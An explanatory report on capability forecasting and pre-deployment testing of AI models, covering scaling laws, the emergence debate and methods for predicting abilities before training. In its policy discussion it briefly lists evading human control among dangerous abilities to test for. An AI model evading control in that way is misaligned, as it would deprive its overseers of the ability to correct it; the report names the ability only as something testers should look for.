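# Testing AI models before release without a theory of which capabilities will emerge

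## What scaling laws predict and what a test rule must fix in advance

Pre-deployment testing of AI models means examining a newly trained model for dangerous abilities before anyone outside the company that built it can use it. Some governments now require some form of this testing, and several large AI companies have promised it in their policies. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a planned model will predict text. They are much worse at forecasting what it will be able to do, and no accepted theory connects the two. People who write testing rules must do so without such a theory, usually before the models those rules will govern exist.

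Here, a capability is something a model can do when competently prompted and equipped, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. A model may have a capability for months before a user discovers it. An emergent capability is one that larger models have and smaller models lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating the trend in the smaller models.

### Loss and the law that predicts it

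Building a language model begins with pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

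Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts tokens. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. A model that assigns the correct token a probability of one half scores 0.69 on that token, and a model that assigns it one in ten scores 2.30, so lower is better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training. For ordinary designs, it is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

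A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to these quantities. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one expression to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because what a person will write next is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by its limited training. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

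Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to check their law, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values, the law gives a size penalty of about 0.083 and a training penalty of about 0.163. Added to the floor of 1.69, they give a predicted loss of about 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, which takes a hundred times the compute, the penalties fall to about 0.038 and 0.086 and the predicted loss to about 1.81.

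These constants were somewhat inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and refitted the formula. The 2022 fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication added further error. The 2022 paper's margins of error were also far too narrow. By the replicators' estimate, margins that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs. The new constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658) shift the predictions a little. The table adds Gopher, an older and larger model with roughly the same training compute as Chinchilla.

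| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss, 2022 constants | Predicted loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla in both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The 2022 advice to increase parameters and data in equal proportion still held after the correction, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as reproduced and robust. The formula is still the most widely used one, but it has to be fitted carefully. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted it to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many training configurations (learning rates and the like) they tried at each size. They could not recover a reliable law with 4 or 16 configurations, and needed 256 to get an accurate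 one. Even then, small errors compounded when they extrapolated to larger models. So loss is predictable only for well-tuned runs of a known kind.

### What the loss leaves open

A loss of 1.94 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. At a loss of 1.81, the number of tokens falls to six. The formula has no term for any task, so nobody can tell from this drop whether the larger model will do long division or find a flaw in a web browser.

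Gopher and Chinchilla show how loosely predicted loss is tied to performance on particular tasks. Chinchilla's predicted loss was about 0.05 lower than Gopher's, and its average score on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, was 67.6%, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla usually did better, but it did worse than Gopher in four of the subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and on four of 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench.

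Researchers at the AI company Anthropic made this contrast into a general argument. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, hold that a model's loss is predictable while its specific abilities are not, and compare the two to seasonal averages and daily weather. Their best-known example is the addition of three-digit numbers by models of the GPT-3 family. Every model below 6 billion parameters got fewer than 1% of the sums right. A model with 13 billion parameters got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. (Whether such jumps are real or an effect of all-or-nothing scoring has been in dispute ever since.)

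A model's average loss can fall smoothly while its ability at one task jumps, because any one task accounts for a tiny share of the tokens it predicts. Suppose that one token in 100,000 belongs to the answer to a sum, and that the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0. The model has gone from almost always wrong to perfect at addition, but its average loss has dropped by only 0.00005, too little to see on a chart.

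Besides sudden jumps, Ganguli and colleagues point out that a language model accepts any text as input, so whole areas of competence can stay unknown until somebody happens to test them. As an example, they gave descriptions of real defendants from Florida to models of increasing size and had them predict who would reoffend, a task they thought nobody should use a language model for. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. When the descriptions included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, a worse ratio than COMPAS's. Accuracy rose with size without a sudden jump, but no developer would have had this task on a list of things to check.

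A year later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), by 24 authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, set out what this meant for regulation. It describes an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which dangerous capabilities can arise without warning and go undetected, both during development and after release. Before training, nobody can say which abilities a given run will produce. Afterwards, there are too many tasks at which a model might excel for anyone to test them all, and users keep finding new ways to get more out of existing models.

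Their appendix on legal definitions faces the same problem. A developer should be able to tell before training whether a rule on training dangerous models applies. But the appendix reports "no rigorous method" for determining in advance whether a planned model will be dangerous. One option it discusses, without making a firm recommendation, is to use training compute as a stand-in, with a threshold at, for example, 10^26 operations. Legislators have since taken up compute thresholds. These thresholds are simple and developers can check them beforehand, but they become outdated as better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations. They are also a poor guide to any particular ability. The model in the bottom row of the table would need about 6 × 10^25 operations, just below the example threshold.

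### What a theory of emergence would have to deliver

The scaling law relates a specific quantity to scale for a particular way of training, with an error that outsiders can check and have in fact corrected. A theory of emergent capabilities, which is still missing, would have to relate abilities to scale in the same checkable way.

To be useful to a regulator, a forecast would have to specify which ability will appear, in terms close to the harm that worries people. That means a description like "helps a novice to grow a dangerous virus" rather than "scores 60% on biology questions", because the real-world effects of a test score are themselves hard to predict. The forecast would also have to specify the scale and the training recipe. The recipe matters because Gopher and Chinchilla came out differently from about the same compute, and because a better algorithm or better data can put a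 smaller model ahead of a larger one. The forecast would also have to include its margin of error, since a prediction that some ability will arrive between 10^25 and 10^28 operations might be correct but too broad to show which generation of models to test for it.

The field had not reached this point in 2022. Ganguli and colleagues reported that, in their experience, abrupt jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare. They listed four open questions: how often the jumps happen, on what kinds of task, why, and whether there are any warning signs.

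Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models reaching the same loss on the same training data have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size or design. If that holds up, a developer could predict what a model can do from tests of an earlier model trained on the same data to the same loss. But no such tests exist for a model that will reach a lower loss than any before it, and test rules are chiefly about those models. The same-data condition is also a serious limitation, because developers change their data from one model to the next.

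### Four choices that every test rule makes

Without such a theory, a rule-maker still has to settle four things:

- which models the rule covers
- which abilities the tests look for
- how the testers carry out the tests
- what result has what consequence

One can ask how the drafters of a statute, a government order or a company policy answered these questions and what they knew at the time.

Anderljung and colleagues propose an early set of answers. They discuss using the compute threshold to decide which models to test. They list a few abilities as salient possibilities to test for: letting a non-expert design and make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, attacking computer systems with unprecedented force, and evading human control. Without a theory of which capabilities will emerge, the list could hardly be complete. They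 ask for evaluations of dangerous capabilities and scrutiny by outside experts. Depending on the results, a model could be released without restriction, released with safeguards, or not released at all.

A test result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do through prompts, tools, extra training or computing time. A rule must therefore specify elicitation as part of the test method, or a model could pass only because testers made little effort. The consequence of a result usually depends on whether the model reaches a capability threshold, a stated level of ability that triggers added safeguards or a delay. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how much ability is too much, often before any model has come near that level.

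A rule-maker can also impose a process duty, which leaves most of the four choices to the developer, who has no theory of emergence either. A process duty requires only that the developer have, publish and follow some method for managing risk, whereas a pre-deployment test duty requires a test before others may use the model.

### The comparison with medicines

A good objection to worrying about forecasts is that a regulator can wait until a model exists and then test it. Drug regulators work this way. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21*, nobody may put a new drug on the interstate market without an approved application, which must contain full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and effective. The application need not explain why the drug works. The FDA, the American drug regulator, says in its guidance *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription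 Drug and Biological Products* (2016) that if how a drug works is unknown, the label must state this. If regulators can approve a drug without knowing how it works, it is hard to see why they should not be able to do the same for software. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to seriously consider approval regulation for the most advanced AI models.

The objection is right that once a model exists, testers can measure any ability they have thought of and have a test for, even if last year's forecast failed. But the comparison leaves out how much a drug application settles before the testing starts.

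Above all, the US drug standard specifies the use for which a drug must be shown to work. A US Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw describes the standard as substantial evidence that the drug is effective "for its intended use". The text of the drug act in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938) ties effectiveness to the conditions of use in the labeling. Investigators therefore know which patients to recruit and what to measure. Registers for medical devices, pesticides and chemicals also ask for a product's purpose, according to *AI Model Registries* (2024), which notes that defining the uses of an AI model can be complex. A developer could state that a model "generates strings of text based on prompts", which is true and would be of some use in a register, but rules out almost nothing that a tester might have to look for. The same model also behaves differently once customers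 have adapted it, which is why *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) doubts that evaluations before release are a reliable regulatory tool for general-purpose models.

The difference between testing drugs and testing AI models is one of degree. Drugs have side effects that no trial foresaw, and the law allows an approval to be withdrawn when new evidence comes in. But a trial observes the drug in the sort of people who will take it, at the doses they will take, so an unforeseen harm has some chance of showing up. A test of a model's chemistry knowledge won't reveal that it can write a working cyberattack. Withdrawal is also less dependable for models. Anderljung and colleagues note that after Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the full model on several websites within a week.

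Tests also take time to build. American law lets a drug company and the regulator agree on the design and size of a trial beforehand, and makes that agreement hard to change once testing has begun. They can do this because they know what the drug is for. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, researchers wanted to find out whether it helped people plan attacks with biological weapons. According to an explainer by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it took almost a year after the release to develop and run the trials. The researchers found no significant help, but if they had, the warning would have come almost a year after the release. To have such a test ready when a model finishes training, somebody must choose which ability to test and start building the test while the model is still being planned, which means forecasting what the model might be able to do.

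## The 2022 curves and the dispute over whether sudden abilities are real

How far ahead anyone can forecast an ability depends partly on whether it appears gradually or suddenly. If a skill improves steadily as models grow, a developer can measure it in small models and extend the trend to the next large one, but this method won't predict a skill that appears all at once. Much of the evidence for sudden abilities comes from a set of charts from 2022, and researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the jumps on them reflect real changes in the models or the way the tests were scored.

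### What Wei and colleagues plotted

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected test results for several families of language models. The models in a family share a design and differ mainly in size. Each chart plots the score on one task against training compute. Most of the models had no special training for the tasks, and the prompt gave them a few worked examples followed by a new question.

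"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) gave the usual definition of emergence. In its charts, scores stay near random guessing until the models reach some critical scale, and then climb well above chance.

On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models didn't improve until 10^23 operations (68 billion parameters). On MMLU, the exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

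A third task, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla failed to beat chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 2.5 × 10^24 operations with the same basic design, so GPT-3's developers had misjudged why their model failed.

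The charts have few points around the apparent jumps. On the MMLU chart, Chinchilla's two largest models differ 66-fold in training compute and Gopher's two largest differ 43-fold, so a steady climb between either pair would look the same as a sudden jump.

The scale at which an ability appears also varies between model families. On 14 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models trained with more compute did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason. A regulator therefore can't assume that the next family will lack an ability until it reaches the compute at which an earlier family gained it. Two of the paper's authors also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by type, by hand, and found no clear pattern in which types improved suddenly. A fairly low share of arithmetic tasks did, although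 arithmetic supplied some of the earliest examples of sudden improvement.

### The argument that the jumps come from the scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), the Stanford computer scientists Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a simpler explanation. They argued that a model's accuracy on single tokens can improve smoothly while its score on whole answers rises sharply, because many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right.

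Their model starts from the loss. If the loss on a token is ℓ, the model gives the correct token a probability of p = exp(−ℓ), which rises smoothly as the loss falls. If an answer has L tokens and all of them must be right, the chance of a correct answer is about p^L. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
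| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising the accuracy per token from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of wrong tokens but triples the number of correct answers. At an accuracy of 0.50 per token, the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but the resulting curves have the same general shape as the published ones.

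They tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on exact answers showed the familiar jump, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must change, insert or delete to correct an answer. A larger set of test questions showed that even the small models gave exact answers more often than chance. However, they had only four model sizes to test, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, so the smooth curves also have large gaps.

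Schaeffer and colleagues then examined the emergent abilities that Wei had listed for BIG-bench. Over 92% of them appeared under two metrics. One gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option of a multiple-choice question, and the other only if the output matches the target exactly. This share is informative because BIG-bench's makers did not score nearly every task with those two metrics alone. They often scored a task in several ways, and at most 5 of their 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence.

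In the last experiments, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When the researchers instead counted only the photographs rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff, a sudden "ability" appeared. Networks that classify handwritten characters or digits showed the same effect when they got credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly.

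These experiments prove that scoring alone can create a jump, but not that it created every jump in language models. The paper claims only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, went further in its account of the work, stating in a heading that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) would be foreseeable.

### Thresholds that survive smoother scoring

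Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and found it incomplete. On six BIG-bench tasks, loss on the correct answers fell even among models whose scores were flat, as it should if the explanation is right. But on three tasks where the models had to write out an answer, the jump remained under metrics that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations weaken this finding, since two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, also change sharply when the error rate per token changes a little.

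Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provided better evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by plotting scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested each model on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens. Models of different sizes had nearly the same scores at the same loss. Scores improved from the start on eight tasks, but on the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam collection called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese) they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise.

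Du and colleagues rescored the two exam collections with continuous metrics. The average probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (lower is better), improved earlier, but only because the models spread their guesses more evenly across the options. On four-option questions, a model that always answers A with full confidence gets 1.5, and one that gives every option a quarter gets 0.75 without knowing any more about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge, and the models got there only after crossing the threshold.

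LaMDA's sudden jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues measured performance with the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that Schaeffer's team divided the score by the number of answer options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing on the four tasks shown, which again looks like emergence.

Du and colleagues found that scores start to improve at a threshold and then rise gradually. This is still a serious problem for forecasting, because a trend line fitted to chance-level scores doesn't show where improvement will begin. A developer who knew the threshold could use a scaling law to work out how large a model must be to cross it. But someone has to train a model past the threshold to discover it, and the figure of 2.2 applies only to the training text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used.

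In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) raise a different objection to the smooth curves. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. An answer of 2724 is only one token away by edit distance, but it is wrong by 7,000. A metric can therefore produce a smooth curve because it ignores what matters about the task. They also object to the numerical test for emergence in the BIG-bench analysis, which divides the total rise in score by the typical step from one model to the next and, by their account, requires a result above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5.

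The survey reports newer evidence on both sides. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share it began to learn them, and the change was sharp even when measured by loss. Sun and Wang (2025), by contrast, analysed 1,186 public models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. Pooling so many models could hide real jumps, though. If each family gains an ability at a different size, as PaLM and GPT-3 did, the average over all families will rise gradually. (Chance differences between otherwise identical training runs can also make a curve look smooth or sudden.)

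By late 2026, reviewers had settled on a middle position. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported cases, because sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends checks before anyone claims emergence, including using a continuous score where possible, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for internal changes that come before the visible jump.

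### How steep the smooth curve has to be

Schaeffer and colleagues' formula uses the probability of the correct token. In practice, software often just takes the model's first choice, and then only the rank of the correct token matters. A token with a probability of 0.28 may rank first or third. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, measured how often the correct token was among the top k choices in 24 models from four families. Calling this rate R and the number of parameters S, they found that for small k

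−log R ∝ S^(−α)

If a task needs N correct tokens in a row, and errors are again independent, the chance of success is

p = R^N ≈ exp(−C · N · S^(−α))

where C is a constant. This chance is close to zero for small models and approaches one for very large ones, and the rise is sharper for longer answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that emergence is a predictable result of a smooth law for single tokens.

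The formula gives the right shape, but the measured exponent is far too small to explain the best-known jump. For the model's first choice, α is below 0.1. In Ganguli and colleagues' addition results, accuracy rose from 8% to 80% as the model grew about thirteenfold, which requires −log p to fall from 2.53 to 0.22, about an eleventh of its value. With α at 0.1, thirteenfold growth reduces −log p by less than a quarter, and matching the jump would take an exponent of about 0.9.

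By this calculation, accuracy on the digits of a sum improved much faster than accuracy on ordinary text. All-or-nothing scoring made the rise look sharper, but per-digit accuracy was already rising steeply, which only someone measuring accuracy on sums could have noticed.

### What the dispute means for a test rule

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a test score can jump without any sudden change in the model's underlying accuracy. That may be little comfort to a regulator, because many harmful tasks are also all-or-nothing, so what a person can get done with the model can jump in the same way. An intruder who completes only nine of the ten steps needed to steal a database fails to steal it. If each step must succeed, the ten-token table also applies to the attack, and raising the success rate per step from 80% to 95% raises the intruder's chance of stealing the database from 11% to 60%.

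Evaluators could use a smooth measure of the separate steps to anticipate this, but only if somebody has identified the steps and knows how success on them translates into harm. The number of steps also matters, since a model that succeeds at 95% of steps completes 60% of ten-step attacks but only 8% of fifty-step ones. An average over the steps can mislead. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on nine steps and never on the tenth. Its average is 89%, and raising that to the tenth power gives a predicted success rate of about 31%, but the true rate is zero. Once a newer model learns the missing step equally well, the rate rises from zero to 90%, so in this case the ability really is sudden.

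Repeated attempts, however, raise the chance of success. An attacker with an 11% chance per attempt has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. This applies to attacks on unmonitored software, but much less to laboratory work, where each failure uses up weeks of work and materials. The same test score can therefore indicate a serious danger in one field and a small one in another, and capability thresholds have to account for this difference.

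Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, and that in this sense the abilities are "still unpredictable". In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei was also unconvinced by the mirage argument and noted, like Ganguli and colleagues, that some abilities may have gone untested, a problem that choosing a better metric doesn't solve.

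A suitable continuous measure can be very useful when one is known. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that, in experiments with 25 collections of training text, such measures made MMLU, two programming tests and two other benchmarks over 80% predictable from 0.01% of the target compute. (Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict than this suggests, because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options.) These measures use the probability a model gives to a known correct answer, but a cyberattack can succeed by many routes, and a model may give a low probability to the one a tester wrote down while being able to carry out another.

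If no smooth measure is available, testers can still learn something from an all-or-nothing test by running it more times, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with arithmetic. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. That many attempts can be run quickly for arithmetic, but not for a simulated attack that takes hours each time.

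## Forecasting a model's abilities before it is trained

If developers could forecast a large model's abilities from small, cheap models, they would know which tests to build before training it. The best-known attempt is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Newer models have surpassed GPT-4, but the forecast still shows what this kind of prediction requires.

### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

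OpenAI first forecast GPT-4's final loss, or prediction error, on the company's own program code, which was not in the training data. It did this by fitting a scaling law to smaller models trained in the same way, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to it.

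The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a test in which models write short programs in the language Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that solve it. From models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI extrapolated the formula

−mean(log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. It recorded its predictions before training ended.

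OpenAI left the test's 15 hardest problems out of this forecast and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Its chart shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for most of the other groups were almost as accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

OpenAI also restricted the fit to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The formula requires this because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single problem that a small model never solved would make the average unusable. OpenAI therefore forecast how quickly models improve at problems that even the small ones sometimes solve. The method can't forecast performance on problems that none of the small models can solve, which matter most to anyone looking for new abilities.

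The report also describes a case where extrapolation failed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, whatever the outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, so a forecaster extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but GPT-4 reversed it. OpenAI wrote that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict" and said it would record predictions for a range of abilities before future large training runs.

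### How often task scores follow a trend

HumanEval might have been a lucky choice. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how common such regularity is, using other researchers' published results, mainly from a 2024 study in which Gadre and colleagues tested models on 46 tasks. In the favourable case, plotting a task's score against a simple transformation of the loss, such as an exponential, gives a straight line that a forecaster can extend.

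Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, behaved this way. Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the other 28 into five types:

- inverse, where scores fall as the loss improves
- nonmonotonic, where scores change direction along the way
- noisy, where scores improve but scatter too widely to extrapolate
- trendless
- breakthrough, where scores stay flat and then rise steeply

The share of predictable tasks would probably differ with other models and tests. Some forecasts also fail because the range of models is too narrow. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues, whose models had similar losses, but did show one among Gadre's more varied models. A harder problem is that small models alone may not show which type a task belongs to, because a breakthrough task shows no trend until the breakthrough.

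Small changes in method can also alter the result. Researchers who compare models trained on different text need a common text for measuring loss, and no choice is obviously right. Gadre and colleagues had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on a mixture called RedPajama. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages instead, the C4 models seemed to do much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, which tests answers to questions in a conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which training text looked better.

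Three of the ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre's and Magnusson's studies showed different trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in Gadre's data but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. The studies differed in the number of answer options, among other things. MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the curves differed greatly in shape and noise. A trend measured in one laboratory is therefore weak evidence about a model that another laboratory trains and tests differently.

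### Why multiple-choice scores stray from the loss

Many of these tests are multiple choice, and the irregularity in those has a fairly good explanation. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions through the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score, across five model families and twelve benchmarks.

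To score a multiple-choice question, testers start with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. They then discard everything except the listed options and rescale the options' probabilities to add up to one. They mark the question right if the correct option has the highest probability.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how strongly the result of each step correlated with training compute on each question. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the rescaling, that share fell to 40%, and the right-or-wrong score correlated with compute even more weakly.

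The rescaling makes scores harder to predict because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If the other three options have 0.2 each, the model gets the question right, but if one of them has 0.6, it gets the question wrong. A larger model can even miss a question that a smaller one got right. The smaller model might give the correct option 0.04 and its nearest rival 0.03, while the larger one, which has learned what a plausible answer looks like, might give them 0.20 and 0.25. The score would then fall from one to zero even though the probability of the correct answer had risen fivefold.

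Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the effects of probability shifting between wrong options don't average out over many questions, because a shift affects accuracy only when one of those options is close to overtaking the correct answer, and shifts in opposite directions need not cancel. Using the Brier score doesn't solve the problem, since it also depends on the wrong options. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found some sign that this might be possible, since the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but at any given probability for the right answer, the probabilities for the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

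Their explanation doesn't cover tests in which the model writes a program or carries out a task, because these have no fixed list of wrong answers.

### Fine-tuning small models to find a later ability

OpenAI's method fails when small models never succeed at a task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) addresses that case. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. Snell and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, weaker models show abilities that only stronger models show from a prompt alone, and that with more examples, even weaker models show them.

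To make a forecast, they begin with a series of models that all score at chance on the task. Snapshots saved during a single training run will do. They fine-tune each snapshot several times, on anything from a few hundred examples to the full set, and plot accuracy against pretraining loss. For each amount of data, the plot is flat down to a certain loss and then rises, which they describe with

accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

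Here L is the model's pretraining loss, E the loss at which improvement begins, B the score before that point and A the steepness of the rise. The starting point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants to fit. Snell and colleagues then extend this second curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should begin to show the ability without fine-tuning, and a scaling law converts that loss into compute.

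They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a public model family, using the version with 3 billion parameters to make forecasts and checking them against the versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss. They also measured how early a forecast could succeed by withholding the better snapshots. On MMLU, the ability appeared at 4.3 times the compute of the best model used for the forecast. The multiple was 3.9 for school mathematics, 2.3 for a grammar test called CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

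Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if its error in loss was within 0.1, which is a wide margin. Under the 2022 scaling law, a model with 3 billion parameters and about 550 billion training tokens needs roughly five times the compute to lower its loss by 0.1. The constants for OpenLLaMA will differ, but the margin is about as large as the longest lead, in compute, of any of their forecasts. Many of the forecasts had much smaller errors.

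All three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2 scored close to zero on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. Snell and colleagues also predicted that a larger LLaMA 2 would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta did not release a larger version, so nobody has been able to check the forecast.

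A warning about models trained with four times the compute could give a developer some time to prepare, unless its next model is a much bigger step than that. But the forecaster needs solved examples of the task for fine-tuning. These are easy to find for school mathematics, but for a dangerous ability they would show how to do something dangerous, and the fine-tuned models would need guarding too. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and that nobody knows whether it speeds up a change inside the model or brings out something already there.

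### Pooling public models

Few organisations can train a series of models just to study trends. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used 77 public models from 21 families. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so the researchers replaced compute with a scale built from test scores.

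Ruan and colleagues collected models' results on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and looked for a few underlying quantities that could explain them all. Three quantities accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within a model family, this general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve relating the three quantities to the score on a new task.

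Ruan and colleagues tested the curves by fitting them to the 47 models with no more compute than the smallest LLaMA 2 and predicting the scores of the 30 above it. Several tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent followed smooth curves, and models scoring only slightly above chance were enough to show where the steep part would begin. Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions held up well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit models that didn't yet exist.

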